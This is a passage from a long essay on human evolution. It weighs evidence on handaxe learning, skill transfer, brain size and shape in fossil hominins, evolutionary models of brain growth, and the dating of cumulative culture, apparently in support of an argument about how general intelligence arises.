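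Even this result is uncertain, because the published list of participants includes only four trainees with more than ten years of experience in carpentry or similar work, all of them men in their forties. Their advantage might come from their age, their strength or a natural talent that had drawn them to crafts. The researchers found that age did not explain the relationship between white matter and the quality of the first handaxe, but they acknowledge that inborn differences may have contributed.

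Hecht and colleagues suggest that "skill begets skill", meaning that learning one technique changes the brain in ways that make the next easier to learn. They call the idea speculative but easy to test. They support it with evidence that people who already have a second language find a third easier, and that highly trained dogs do better at a new problem. But they also cite London taxi drivers, who memorise the layout of some 25,000 streets. The drivers' brains change measurably as they learn, and afterwards they are worse than other people at learning new visual and spatial information, so practising one skill can apparently impair other abilities as well as improve them.

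Psychologists have studied far transfer much more thoroughly in other activities. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet, 2017) pooled experiments in which children learned chess, learned music or trained their working memory. On average, the children seemed to improve slightly in other mental abilities and at school. But the gains were smaller in better-designed experiments, especially those where the comparison group also did something engaging. Sala and Gobet concluded that far transfer rarely occurs. Strong chess players tend to be more intelligent than average, probably because intelligent people do well at chess and keep playing.

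Studies of chess lessons are an imperfect guide to handaxe making, because the skills differ and a few months of lessons at school are not comparable to a childhood spent among knappers. Results from children also don't settle how far training transfers in AI systems. Still, it would be surprising if knapping improved general thinking when chess does not. Chunking suggests why neither should do much, since the patterns an expert learns are specific to the skill. Knowing the King's Indian Defence or having a feel for platform angles doesn't help someone plan a journey.

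### How learning in one lifetime can affect selection

Toolmaking could have made hominins more generally capable even if practice at knapping improves only knapping, because selection could have favored inherited abilities that help with both knapping and other tasks.

Parents pass on some of the genes that made a skill easy for them to learn, but not the skill itself. Suppose a group of hominins depends on stone tools, which every child must learn to make. Some children learn faster than others, partly because of their genes. The faster ones get more meat or waste less time, and so leave more children. Over many generations, genes that help with learning the skill become more common, although every child still has to learn it. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect. As Stout describes it, an adaptable brain lets a species stumble on a good trick, and selection then favours anything that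 makes the trick easier or more reliable to learn.

A standard equation from animal breeding shows how fast this could go:

R = h²S

Here S is the difference between the average parent and the average member of the population, with parents counted once for each child. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation that parents pass on genetically, and R is the resulting change in the next generation. In a made-up case, the average hominin needs 225 hours to master handaxes, the average parent needs two hours less, and the heritability is 0.3. The next generation then learns 0.6 hours faster. If nothing else changed, 100 generations, or about 2,500 years, would cut the learning time by 60 hours.

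Nobody knows the real numbers. Pargeter's trainees varied greatly in how fast they learned, so there would have been variation for selection to act on, but no one has measured how heritable an aptitude for knapping is. Archaeologists even dispute whether handaxe-makers copied the design, reinvented it or partly inherited it. A skill that takes hundreds of hours and a lot of good flint to learn may also remain confined to a few specialists, and Pargeter and colleagues note that small groups of experts are apt to lose such skills. Selection for knapping would then have been patchy.

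The argument depends mainly on which abilities selection would have favoured. If planning and flexible attention help people learn to knap, then selection for learning to knap quickly would also have improved those abilities, and hominins could have used them for anything. Similarly, a school that admitted only children who picked up chess quickly would probably have pupils who were good at other subjects, even if chess lessons improved nothing but chess. So the weak evidence about planning tests matters more here than the discouraging evidence about far transfer.

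With a correlation of 0.36, a group of people whose second handaxes scored one standard deviation above average would score only about a third of a standard deviation above average on the card test, and their children would inherit only part of that advantage. Even so small an effect could add up over thousands of generations, though the same would be true of any other difficult skill that hominins had to learn, such as tracking or finding underground food.

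Selection could also have made knapping easier without making anyone cleverer. It might have produced a special aptitude for knapping, so that there was less to learn, or it might have improved the hand, which would help with toolmaking but not with mathematics. Key reports that people with bigger hands and stronger precision grips use handaxes more efficiently. He also describes a 1.42-million-year-old *Homo erectus* hand bone with a small projection that steadies the middle of the hand, a feature previously known only in later humans. The projection may have evolved because of the strain of using heavy tools, although Key allows that such hands may have come first and made the tools possible.

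### Did handaxes keep improving?

If selection kept favouring better knappers, and bigger brains made better knappers, handaxes should have improved as brains grew. In *The influence of cognitive evolution on handaxe making skill in the Acheulean*, Muller, Shipton and colleagues (2026) tested this with 3D scans of 1,108 handaxes from 12 sites in eastern Africa and the southern Levant, covering much of the Acheulean. The researchers measured how well the makers had thinned, shaped and sharpened each one.

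Handaxe makers became more skilled during the first half of the Acheulean. The best handaxes in the sample begin to appear by about a million years ago, and after that there was no noticeable improvement, regardless of any changes in brains and hands. The quality of the stone made no noticeable difference to skill. The sign of skill that makers most often achieved was a good balance between the two faces, which is difficult and which they seem to have aimed for throughout. Muller and colleagues think that the evolution of the mind probably contributed to the early improvement, but that other explanations must account for the differences between later handaxes.

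This is a problem for the view that handaxes drove brain growth all the way to *Homo sapiens*, because much of that growth came after the handaxes in this sample had stopped improving. Pargeter and colleagues had supported a different chronology, in which thinner, more regular handaxes appeared in the later Acheulean, along with prepared platforms and a rapid increase in brain size between about 780,000 and 400,000 years ago.

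The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. The 12 sites do not include Boxgrove or anywhere else in Europe, and scans of finished tools can miss a change in technique that leaves much the same shape. Also, once a handaxe is thin, sharp and balanced, a cleverer maker has little left to improve, so scores could have stayed level after a million years ago even if minds went on changing. But if that is why the scores stayed level, handaxes stop being a useful measure of those minds at about that date, when the brain still had several hundred millilitres left to grow.

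## What brain evolution shows

Brains roughly tripled in size between *Australopithecus* and living people. The pattern of that growth also tests premise 1, that natural selection shaped hominins on a small range of tasks. If knapping caused the growth, brains should have grown wherever hominins depended on stone tools, and the growth should have slowed once they had mastered knapping. If many pressures caused it, brains could have grown at different rates in different times and places. A sudden jump in brain size would suggest that individual minds had crossed a threshold, which would support premise 3, that human generality comes more from evolved minds than from inherited culture.

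### Measuring a brain that has gone

Braincase size is an excellent guide to brain size. In primates, the braincase's volume in millilitres is virtually the same number as the brain's weight in grams, as Cofran, Hurst and Hawks (2026) note in *Brain structure and function in Homo naledi*.

Brain size relative to the body is much less certain. Researchers divide the brain's weight by the weight expected for an animal of that body size, and call the result the encephalization quotient. To do this, they have to estimate body weight from bones. Cofran and colleagues studied LES1, a skull with a volume of 610 ml that, unusually, was found with part of the same individual's skeleton. The hip and shoulder joints suggest a body weight of 37 to 51 kg, which gives a quotient of 3.7 to 4.5. For many other species, the skull and leg bones come from different individuals, which may not even have belonged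 to the same species.

To compare shapes, researchers make an endocast, a physical or digital cast of the inside of the skull. Cofran and colleagues placed 29 fixed anatomical points and 906 sliding points on each endocast. Software then scaled all the endocasts to one size, lined them up and measured how far apart the matching points remained. LES1 lacked 356 of its points even after the team mirrored each side to fill gaps in the other. The team estimated the missing points 15 times, using a different fossil or an average as the guide each time. The 15 versions differed from one another less than any two *Homo erectus* endocasts in the sample did, so the missing bone has little effect on this comparison.

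Even a perfect endocast shows only some of the grooves on the brain's surface, and the eye sockets and the rest of the face also affect the endocast's shape. LES1 is wide at the sides of the frontal lobe, near areas that people use for speech and toolmaking. Cofran and colleagues think those areas may have been enlarged, but they acknowledge that the width may simply reflect how the lobe sits above the eyes.

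### Growth within species or between them

If one species' brains grow from 600 ml to 700 ml and its successor's grow from 700 ml to 800 ml, all the growth has happened within species. If the first species instead stays at 600 ml and the second at 800 ml, all the growth has happened between species. A graph of brain size against time could look much the same in both cases.

To separate the two, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, compared each skull's date with the average date for its species. In simplified form, their model is

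log C = a + b₁T̄ + b₂(T − T̄) + b₃M̄ + b₄(M − M̄)

where C is the skull's volume, T its date, M the logarithm of body mass, and a bar marks the average for the species. The model also allows for how closely the species are related. A trend between species would show up in b₁ and a trend within them in b₂.

The researchers had 285 skull volumes and 431 estimates of body mass. Because dates, family trees and species labels are uncertain, they ran the analysis on 1,000 versions of the data and counted an effect as real only if it was significant in at least 95% of them. Skulls became larger over time within species, but the trend between species was not significant. Species with bigger bodies had bigger brains, but bigger individuals within a species did not. The variables in the equation account for about 61% of the variation in log brain size. The whole model, which includes ancestry and differences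 between species, accounts for about 94%.

The growth also sped up. More recent species tended to have steeper trends, with a correlation of 0.74, or 0.9 without the Neanderthals, whose brains grew fastest of all. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* (Miller, Barton and Nunn, 2019) also found acceleration. By a standard measure of fit, its best model was about 18 times better supported than a similar one with steady growth.

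Body mass is again the weak point. Of the 285 skulls, 184 had no body mass estimate, so Püschel and colleagues gave each of those a random value from the range for its species, matched by period and region where there were enough fossils. Random values tend to hide any link between brain size and body mass within a species, so some of the apparent growth in relative brain size could be growth in bodies. This probably doesn't overturn the finding, because the team got the same results when they filled the gaps another way, and the link is weak within living primate species.

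Tattersall reads the fossils quite differently. He sees repeated periods of stasis, both regional and worldwide, and argues that growth driven by social or other processes within species should have been smoother. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, used 14 earlier studies and grouped the skulls into intervals of 100,000 years. He found four phases:

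| Years ago | Brain size in the lineage leading to modern humans |
|---|---|
| 3.2–2.0 million | Little change |
| 2.0–1.5 million | Growth |
| 1.5–0.7 million | Little change |
| 700,000–10,000 | Growth |

These results can be reconciled because Gingerich examined when brains grew, while Püschel and colleagues examined whether the growth happened within species. Brains could have grown in two long phases, with the growth in each phase taking place within species. Neither study shows a single large jump, although a fairly abrupt change could go undetected in an interval of 100,000 years, which contains about 4,000 generations.

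Gingerich also found that brain size typically changed by 0.15 standard deviations from one generation to the next. Seven such changes in the same direction would move the average by a whole standard deviation. Over hundreds of thousands of years, nearly all the changes must have cancelled out. A slight bias towards larger brains was enough to produce the increase seen in the fossils, without any single strong pressure from knapping or anything else.

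Some changes in brain size may have little to do with thinking. *Different environmental variables predict body and brain size evolution in Homo* (Will, Krapp and colleagues, 2021) reports that temperature was a major predictor of body size in *Homo* over the last million years. PsyPost's *Evolution may have capped human brain size to balance energy costs* describes research finding that brain growth slowed after about 300,000 years ago and peaked about 100,000 years ago. Since then, brains have been larger in glacial periods and smaller in warm ones, perhaps because a large brain is harder to keep cool.

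### Two changes of shape

Two areas low in the human frontal lobe are active in speech. In chimpanzees and other apes, a groove usually separates the corresponding areas. In humans, the front of the brain has expanded and pushed these areas down and back, leaving a different pattern of grooves. An endocast can preserve enough of the grooves to distinguish the two patterns.

*The primitive brain of early Homo* (Ponce de León et al., 2021) found the ape-like arrangement in early *Homo* from Africa and from Dmanisi in Georgia. The Dmanisi sample was only five individuals, who lived more than 1.7 million years ago (Olena, *Early humans brains were more apelike than modern*). African *Homo* younger than 1.5 million years had a more human-like frontal lobe, as did all the *Homo erectus* from Southeast Asia. *Broca's area, variation and taxic diversity in early Homo from Koobi Fora* (Beaudet and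 de Jager, 2023) later confirmed the ape-like arrangement in a Kenyan skull about 1.9 million years old.

So hominins struck stone flakes for about a million years, and some left Africa, before the earliest known human-like frontal lobe. Simple toolmaking evidently didn't need one. Ponce de León and colleagues, quoted in Freethink's *Our ancestors first developed humanlike brains 1.7 million years ago*, suggest that "cultural innovation triggered changes in cortical interconnectivity". If they are right, culture helped to build the evolved mind, and premise 3 separates the two too sharply. But the dates are too coarse to show whether the innovations or the brain changes came first, and a better brain could equally have produced the innovations.

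Parts of the frontal lobe also changed at different times. Falk (2014), in *Interpreting sulci on hominin endocasts*, finds that a groove higher up in the frontal lobe of *Australopithecus* was already more humanlike than in apes. Specialists often disagree about such grooves. One reviewer of Beaudet and de Jager's study said the field had reached little consensus in a century.

The other change is more recent and concerns the shape of the braincase, which is round in living people but was long and low in Neanderthals and other earlier *Homo*. Much of the difference comes from a bulge towards the top and back of the head, over the parietal lobes. *Functional craniology and brain evolution* (2014) treated roundness as either present or absent because no extinct group was known with an intermediate shape, a gap that would have fitted a sudden change.

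In 2018 Simon Neubauer, Jean-Jacques Hublin and Philipp Gunz published a study of endocasts from 20 fossil *Homo sapiens* that makes a sudden change much less likely. The oldest, from about 300,000 years ago, already had brains of modern size but not of modern shape. The braincase became rounder gradually and reached the present range of shapes between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago.

Rounding probably reflects a change in how babies' brains grow. *Evolution, development, and plasticity of the human brain* (2013) reports that a human brain grows from about 400 ml at birth to about 1,350 ml in adulthood, with a spurt in the first two years that chimpanzees lack, and that the braincase becomes rounder early in this growth. Nobody knows whether having a rounder brain changes how people think. The possibility matters because people who credit culture with recent human achievements often assume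 that the earliest *Homo sapiens* had minds like ours. Their brains were as large as ours, but the shape kept changing for another 200,000 years.

### An energy budget for the brain

Researchers have mostly tried to explain why brains grew by looking for correlations among living primates. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* brings together 44 such studies, and their results depend on how brain size is measured. Social life correlates with absolute brain size, while diet and the pace of life correlate with brain size relative to the body. It is also unclear whether living in large groups favours big brains or big brains make large groups possible.

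González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, tried to get round this by simulating the evolution of a brain in kilograms. Their model works as follows:

1. Each simulated female divides her body between brain, reproductive tissue and everything else. Every kilogram costs energy to grow and to maintain, and brain tissue costs about ten times as much to maintain as ordinary tissue.
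2. Part of the brain's energy pays for learning and remembering skills. An adult's skill turns out to be proportional to the size of her brain, at roughly three terabytes per kilogram.
3. She uses her skills to get food, which supplies the energy for further growth. Her mother helps while she is young.
4. Her genes set how much of that energy each tissue receives at each age. Mutants with a different schedule spread if they leave more offspring, until no mutant can do better.

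Leaving aside the mother's help, the share of the available energy that a female obtains is

c/(c + d)

where c is her competence and d the difficulty of the challenge. In the version that produces human-sized brains, c = e^(0.6x), where x is her skill in terabytes, and d is 1.15 for a challenge from nature. With no skill she gets 47% of the energy, with two terabytes 74%, and with four terabytes 91%. The second pair of terabytes is worth less than the first, but still worth having.

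Cooperation and competition change this calculation. If two females of the same age cooperate, the model can replace x with the geometric mean of their skills. When the two are equally skilled, a female who raises her own skill by 10% raises the pair's by only about 5%, so she does better to put less energy into her brain and rely on her partner. If two females compete, d is the rival's competence, so two equal rivals each get c/(c + c), or half the energy, however competent they both become. An arms race therefore increases the energy spent on brains without getting anyone more food, and in many runs the population eventually evolves away from large brains and breeds early.

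González-Forero and Gardner then searched for the mix of challenges that best reproduced the brain and body of an adult woman.

| Challenge | Share in the best fit | Effect of facing more of it |
|---|---|---|
| Alone against nature | 60% | Larger brain |
| With a partner against nature | 30% | Smaller brain |
| Pair against pair | 10% | Usually a smaller brain, in a much smaller body |
| One against one | 0% | Larger or smaller brain, but not human proportions |

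The model predicts a brain of 1.28 kg, very close to the observed 1.31 kg. The percentages are shares of the challenges an individual faces, not measures of how much each type of challenge contributed to brain growth. In the model, ecological challenges increase brain size and social ones mostly reduce it. With ecological challenges alone, brains reach the size of a Neanderthal's.

### What the result depends on

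In González-Forero and Gardner's model, human-sized brains evolve only if each new skill still brings in much more energy. When the returns to learning fall quickly, brains stay smaller. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture may have kept the returns high by giving young people more to learn, so ecology may have driven brain growth only because of culture. However, their model doesn't include culture. In the commentary *Sizing up human brain evolution*, McElreath (2018) calls any such connection speculative and adds that some of the predicted sizes are sensitive to details such as how skill leads to reproductive success.

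The study's design also favored the ecological explanation. For several poorly measured quantities, such as the energy that learning takes, the researchers chose values that made the simulated females grow like real ones when they faced only ecological challenges. They then added social challenges to a model that already worked fairly well without them. These social challenges are also simple. Partners and rivals are always the same age and always seeking food, so the model leaves out gossip, courtship and teaching.

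The simulation's most important assumption for premise 1 is that skills are domain-general. A single quantity of skill applies to every challenge, and the natural environment has one constant level of difficulty. The simulation therefore can't show whether varied tasks produce general minds, because its minds are general from the start. Muthukrishna's cultural model has the same limitation. The simulation's result counts somewhat against Yudkowsky's sketch of human evolution, in which the need to outwit other people drove much of the change.

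### A by-product of fertility?

The 2018 model found only where evolution would stop. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, also modelled the path it took. In this model, selection acts directly only on the number of mature ovarian follicles, the structures that release eggs, and brain size increases because it is genetically correlated with that number. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, call the human brain a spandrel, which is biologists' term for a by-product of selection for something else.

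This result gives much weaker support than it seems to for the idea that general intelligence was a by-product of narrow selection. The model assumes that everyone has the same chance of surviving each year and that fertility is proportional to the number of follicles, so only follicle number could be under direct selection. Big brains are still useful in the model, because they bring in energy that supports follicles later in life. Similarly, a gardener who sows seed only from the plants with the most fruit may end up with bigger leaves. The leaves are a by-product in González-Forero's sense, but they are hardly an accident, since leaves feed the fruit.

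The new calculations change one part of the explanation. A harder environment and better returns to learning change how bodies develop, so that genes for a larger brain also tend to give their owner more follicles at later ages. They don't make the brain a more direct target of selection. The lineage's history also matters. In these calculations, a population whose ancestors had small bodies can lose its brain almost entirely under the challenges that suit *Homo sapiens*.

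González-Forero and Gómez-Robles checked the simulated histories against fossils. The history for *Homo sapiens* fits reasonably well and takes about as long as the 2.8 million years since *Homo* appeared. The simulated Neanderthals reach their full brain size far too early. The simulated *Homo habilis* brain varies between 400 and almost 1,000 g before reaching the right average, while the fossils range from about 500 to 800 ml. Most of these final averages are also poor evidence for the model, because the researchers chose each species' mix of challenges to match them.

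They also cite genetic evidence linking brains to fertility. Genes associated with skull shape are more active in the female reproductive system, the brain and the testes use many of the same genes, and some mutations that affect male reproduction can produce an unusually large head. This evidence is consistent with the model but is only a weak test of it, because many genes affect several organs. It also can't be used to date any change in the brain, and there is no ancient DNA from most of the period that could be used instead.

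### Small brains in recent times

*Homo naledi* lived in South Africa between about 335,000 and 241,000 years ago, when early *Homo sapiens* was already living elsewhere in Africa. Its brain measured 465 to 610 ml, no larger than a large gorilla's. Cofran and colleagues compared the *naledi* endocast LES1 with those of 80 living people and 13 other fossils, and found its shape closest to that of Indonesian *Homo erectus*, whose brains were 30–80% larger. Several *naledi* endocasts also have a human-like arrangement of grooves in the frontal lobe. So an ape-sized hominin brain could be partly human-like.

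Claims about what *naledi* did with that brain are much more disputed. Its bones lie in pitch-dark chambers 30 metres underground, more than 80 metres from any present entrance. Cofran and colleagues argue that *naledi* repeatedly carried its dead there, which may have required fire for light. Hawks helped to describe the LES1 skull, so he is not a neutral judge of this. Other archaeologists dispute the further claim that *naledi* dug graves, which would be the oldest known. Its finger bones suggest that it regularly made and used stone tools, but the cave contains no clear stone industry. Even Cofran and colleagues think it is too early to credit *naledi* with the more advanced tools that appeared in Africa at about this time.

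*Homo floresiensis*, from the Indonesian island of Flores, is the better test because its toolmaking is less in doubt. It stood about a metre tall and lived between about 100,000 and 50,000 years ago. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* reports that its brain was about 430 ml, barely above the chimpanzee average, yet it made sophisticated tools and could perhaps navigate.

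Brain volume has some bearing on mental ability, but it clearly isn't the only factor. Primate species with larger brains tend to do better on mental tests, although small-brained lemurs match bigger-brained relatives on many of them. Making good stone tools is also only a modest test of generality, and nobody knows whether a *Homo floresiensis* child brought up among modern humans could have learned to read.

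### Narrow tasks and evolved minds

*Homo floresiensis* depended on tools but kept, or went back to, a very small brain, which counts against the view that toolmaking was enough to drive brain growth. Perhaps a large brain needed more food than its benefits justified on an island where food was scarce. If so, brain growth depended on diet as well as on tools, which makes the history less narrow than premise 1 requires. The second long phase of growth, starting about 700,000 years ago, also came too late to be explained by the making of the handaxes in Muller's sample. Skulls can't settle whether selection favoured a handful of other skills or hundreds, because they show how large brains became but not which skills the growth served.

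The skulls support the weaker version of premise 3, in which evolved minds supplied the capacity to learn and culture supplied most of what people learned. Hominin brains changed so much in size and arrangement that individual ability very likely changed too. But by Tattersall's averages, brains have shrunk by 11% since the Ice Age, and farming, writing and the moon rocket all came after brain size peaked.

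## When culture began to accumulate

At some point hominins began to make tools that no individual could have invented alone. The date matters for premise 3, that human generality comes more from evolved minds than from inherited culture. If such tools appeared as soon as brains grew, better minds are the natural explanation. If hominins had large brains long before they made such tools, they must have lacked something else, such as good teaching or enough people to learn from.

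### Counting the steps in a tool

Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, date the start of cumulative culture to about 600,000 years ago. They used published descriptions of stone tools from the last 3.3 million years to count the techniques used to make each one. Their checklist of 33 techniques, taken from their *A Dataset Describing the Manufacturing of Stone Tools Over 3 Million Years* (2023), includes heating the stone so that it flakes better, grinding an edge, and pressing off small flakes instead of striking them. Each technique counts once, however often the knapper repeats it.

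A count of steps means little unless we know roughly what hominins could have done without cumulative culture. Paige and Perreault took their baseline from the tools of living primates, from people with no experience of knapping, and from an experiment in random flaking. Paige explains some of these scores in his doctoral thesis, *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions* (2022). Chimpanzees in the Taï forest of Côte d'Ivoire crack nuts with a hammer and an anvil, which counts as two steps. Chimpanzees in the Goualougo Triangle, in the Republic of Congo, fish for termites with a brush-tipped stick, which counts as six. They strip the stick, bite it to length, split it, fray the end with their teeth, separate the fibres, and later pull the brush through a closed fist to restore it.

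The random flaking comes from an experiment in Moore and Perston (2016), *Experimental Insights into the Cognitive Significance of Early Stone Tools*. The knapper picked at random among the places on a stone where a blow would work, struck off a large flake, and picked again, with no plan for the finished shape. Some stones ended up looking like handaxes, and others like the prepared cores that archaeologists usually take as a sign of forethought. The most elaborate sequence scored five steps.

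The stone cores from Nyabusosi 18, a Ugandan site about 1.8 million years old, are a good worked example because their makers did everything the random knapper did and slightly more.

| Step | Random flaking | Nyabusosi 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Strike with a hard hammer | Yes | Yes |
| Hold the core in the hand | Yes | Yes |
| Turn the core between blows | Yes | Yes |
| Shape one face with flakes struck inwards from around the edge | Yes | Yes |
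| Remove a flake that runs past the middle of the face | Yes | Yes |
| Chip the striking platform to prepare it | No | Yes |
| Strike flakes along the sides to keep the face curved | No | Yes |
| Total | 5 | 7 |

Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) gives a baseline of one to six toolmaking steps. Tools made before 1.8 million years ago fall within that range. Those made between 1.8 million and 600,000 years ago took four to seven steps, and after that the number of steps rises. The Boxgrove handaxes, about 500,000 years old, took nine steps by the count in Paige's thesis. Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago* mentions a 10,000-year-old blade from Finland that took 19.

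In his thesis, Paige had used much the same method but arrived at a far earlier date. The seven steps at Nyabusosi exceeded the six of the termite probe, so he concluded that hominins either had cumulative culture by about 1.8 million years ago or were under strong selection to acquire it. Two years later, he and Perreault treated four to seven steps as overlapping with the baseline. Whether one extra step counts therefore changes the estimated date by more than a million years.

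The later date is safer because it rests on a margin of six or seven steps, whereas a margin of one is well within the error of a count like this. Paige got the six steps of the termite probe by pooling what different chimpanzees did, so perhaps no single chimpanzee does all six. The steps also vary in size, since biting a stick to length is hardly equivalent to preparing a striking platform.

### How sudden was the change?

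Paige's thesis gives the figures for 56 toolmaking sequences.

| Years ago | Sequences | Fewest steps | Median | Most steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 million–800,000 | 12 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 770,000–12,000 | 28 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Last 12,000 | 16 | 6 | 11.5 | 19 |

To estimate when the pace picked up, Paige divided the past into intervals of 100,000 years and counted how many steps hominins added to their longest known sequence in each. If the maximum rose from seven steps to nine, for instance, that interval scored two. He then fitted a model in which new steps arrive at random, at one average rate before some date and a different rate after it, and used the data to estimate that date. The model gives a 90% probability that the change came between 740,000 and 40,000 years ago.

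That range is already wide, and it gets wider when the analysis accounts for uneven sampling. Only 12 of the 56 sequences are older than 770,000 years, and a bigger sample is more likely to contain something exceptional. Suppose that in every period, one toolmaking tradition in 20 reached 13 steps. A sample of 12 would include at least one such tradition 46% of the time, and a sample of 44 would do so 90% of the time, so toolmaking would seem to have become more complex even though nothing had changed. When Paige thinned out the recent sites to match the early ones, and allowed for errors in dating and counting, the range stretched from the present to 3.39 million years ago, which is nearly the whole history of stone tools, though the last million years remained the most likely period.

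The medians are better evidence, because extra sites make a new longest sequence more likely but don't lengthen the typical one. The median doubled from five steps to ten, so tools did become more complicated, though we can't tell from these data whether the change was sudden.

Another weakness is that Paige and Perreault's published dataset has no entries from Asia, South America or West Africa, partly because they needed detailed descriptions that some research traditions seldom produce. They also warn that archaeologists tend to write about the most advanced objects at a site, and may describe the handaxes at length while neglecting the plain cores found with them.

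Counting steps is also only one way to measure complexity. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* looks at how the steps depend on one another. Detaching an Oldowan flake involves four levels of nested goals. A late Acheulean knapper who first prepares the platform adds only one technique but raises the number of levels to six, so the late Acheulean stands out more on this measure than in a simple count. A count of steps would also record an improvement as a decline if it made a technique simpler, as when animals pass on a migration route that gets shorter over the generations.

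### Why handaxes stayed the same

Handaxes are the hardest evidence to reconcile with the view that culture was already accumulating a million years ago. Their basic design hardly changed over their whole history and looks much the same across Africa, Europe and much of Asia. Most archaeologists assume that each generation learned the design from the last. Corbey, Jagich and colleagues (2016) doubt this in *The acheulean handaxe* and suggest that genes at least partly controlled the design.

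Their main argument concerns copying errors. People copying an object by eye typically get its size wrong by 3% to 5%, and the next person copies the mistake. If each knapper copied the size of one older handaxe with a random error of 3%, the typical deviation from the original size after n copies would be roughly 3% × √n, or 30% after 100 copies. Corbey and colleagues estimate that people made handaxes for about 100,000 generations. One study of a large sample found that handaxes varied less in size than copying errors would predict.

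But the calculation assumes that nobody corrects the errors. A knapper whose handaxe comes out too big for her hand will notice when she tries to butcher with it, and will make the next one smaller. Corbey and colleagues reply that copying errors would have caused a lot of variation no matter how closely the design was tied to its use. This seems wrong, because errors can't build up for long if every generation rejects the tools that work badly.

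Corbey and colleagues also point to handaxes from the Bose Basin in China, some 1,500 kilometres beyond the area where archaeologists had expected to find any. If hominins there went many generations without suitable stone, they could hardly have kept the skill alive by teaching. Corbey and colleagues suggest that the genes for handaxe making lay dormant until forest fires exposed good stone. But selection can't weed out harmful mutations in a gene while it is dormant. Moore and Perston's experiment offers a simpler explanation. If random flaking can produce rough handaxes, hominins in China could have arrived at them independently.

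The best part of the genetic argument is its comparison with birds, which shows that a complicated object doesn't prove a culture. Long-tailed tits build a round nest from thousands of pieces of lichen, moss and spider's web, with little or no cultural learning. Hand-raised New Caledonian crows make leaf tools without ever having seen one, although their tools are never as sophisticated as those of wild crows. Corbey and colleagues think handaxe making could have worked like this, with young knappers inheriting the basics and refining them by watching others.

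If they are right, the handaxe was the product of a specialised instinct, like a beaver's dam, and is a bad precedent for general capability arising from narrow selection. Living people show no sign of such an instinct, and Pargeter's trainees were still struggling with handaxes after 80 hours of lessons. This doesn't rule out the hypothesis, because our ancestors might have lost the instinct once they stopped making handaxes. But nobody has found a gene for knapping, and the hypothesis depends mostly on the weaknesses of rival explanations.

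Claudio Tennie, of the University of Tübingen, offers another rival explanation, that early toolmakers kept reinventing their tools. Snyder and Tennie, in *What kind of culture did early hominin toolmakers have?*, distinguish know-how that people have to copy, such as how to dance a tango, from know-how they could work out alone, which may include how to crack a stone to get a sharp edge. Growing up among sharp flakes and hammerstones would have encouraged a young hominin to work out the rest. Tools would then have stayed the same because similar hands, stones and needs kept leading to the same solution.

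Defenders of social learning can also explain the sameness of handaxes. Corbey and colleagues report that some of them think hominins imitated one another so faithfully that the design hardly changed. Paige suggests that short childhoods may have left hominins too little time to learn anything harder. He also thinks archaeologists exaggerate the sameness by grouping a million years of varied tools under one loosely defined label. Even Corbey and colleagues accept that handaxes became smaller, thinner and more finely made.

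The late Acheulean also shows some signs of new ideas. At Jaljulia, in Israel, some handaxes from this period bear the scar of one large, deliberately planned flake, so a knapper had used a finished tool as raw material for another. *Late Acheulian stone-working by the riverbank* treats such pieces as evidence of cumulative culture, because they build one invention on another.

### Teaching people to make flakes

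Experiments with living people can show which techniques someone can discover alone. In 2022 Snyder, Tennie and Jonathan Reeves tested 25 people who knew nothing about knapping, and all of them worked out early knapping techniques on their own, according to Popular Archaeology's *Stone tool-making practiced by early humans may not have required cultural transmission*. So Oldowan tools are poor evidence of cumulative culture.

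That result reflects the participants more than the ease of making stone tools, because they had modern human brains and had grown up with knives and broken glass. Bandini, Motes-Rodrigo and colleagues (2021), in *Naïve, unenculturated chimpanzees fail to make and use flaked stone tools*, gave eleven chimpanzees a similar opportunity under several conditions, and none succeeded. Proffitt, de Sousa Medeiros and colleagues (2025), in *Flake production*, however, found sharp flakes that wild capuchin monkeys in Brazil had made by accident while cracking nuts. Early hominins may therefore have had sharp flakes available long before anyone made one on purpose. But recognising their use and making more apparently took a better mind than a chimpanzee's, so the evidence favours premise 3 for the earliest tools.

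Thomas Morgan and colleagues had seemed to find the opposite in 2015. They arranged 184 people in chains, in which each person learned from the one before how to make stone flakes. Some learners saw only the finished flakes, some watched a knapper, and others had a teacher who could use gestures or speech. Learners did worst when they saw only the flakes and best when their teachers could talk. *The neural underpinnings of repeated skill transfer in human cultural evolution* cites this experiment as a demonstration that knapping depends on social learning.

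Morgan's experiment shows that teaching helps people learn faster and better, while Snyder's shows that they can get started without it. The two findings are compatible. Paige cautiously concludes from Morgan's results that hominins who relied on stone flakes would have been under selection for better ways of teaching and learning. If so, even tools that a person could invent alone may have helped culture develop.

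Neither experiment is much evidence about handaxes as good as Boxgrove's, which take far longer to learn. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* places the earliest evidence of cumulative culture between 750,000 and 125,000 years ago, partly because of such handaxes and partly because of stone-tipped spears. Making one of these spears requires preparing a shaft, a point and usually an adhesive, and each is useless for this purpose without the others. This reasoning is separate from Paige and Perreault's but leads to a similar date.

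### Brains and tools compared

Hominin brains had been growing, on and off, for more than a million years before tools began to change quickly. This is still a puzzle, because if bigger brains made people inventive, inventions should have accumulated all along. Archaeologists also used to puzzle over a smaller gap, of about 100,000 years, between the first people with modern skeletons and the first signs of modern behaviour, but newer finds have closed most of it.

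To some extent, tools became more complex when brains grew. They first rose slightly above the baseline of complexity about 1.8 million years ago, during the first of Gingerich's two phases of brain growth. They then changed little for a million years, and became much more complex soon after the second phase began. The timing matches better than critics of premise 3 might expect, but both sets of dates are rough. The match also can't show whether brain growth caused the change in tools, the reverse, or both, as in Muthukrishna's model.

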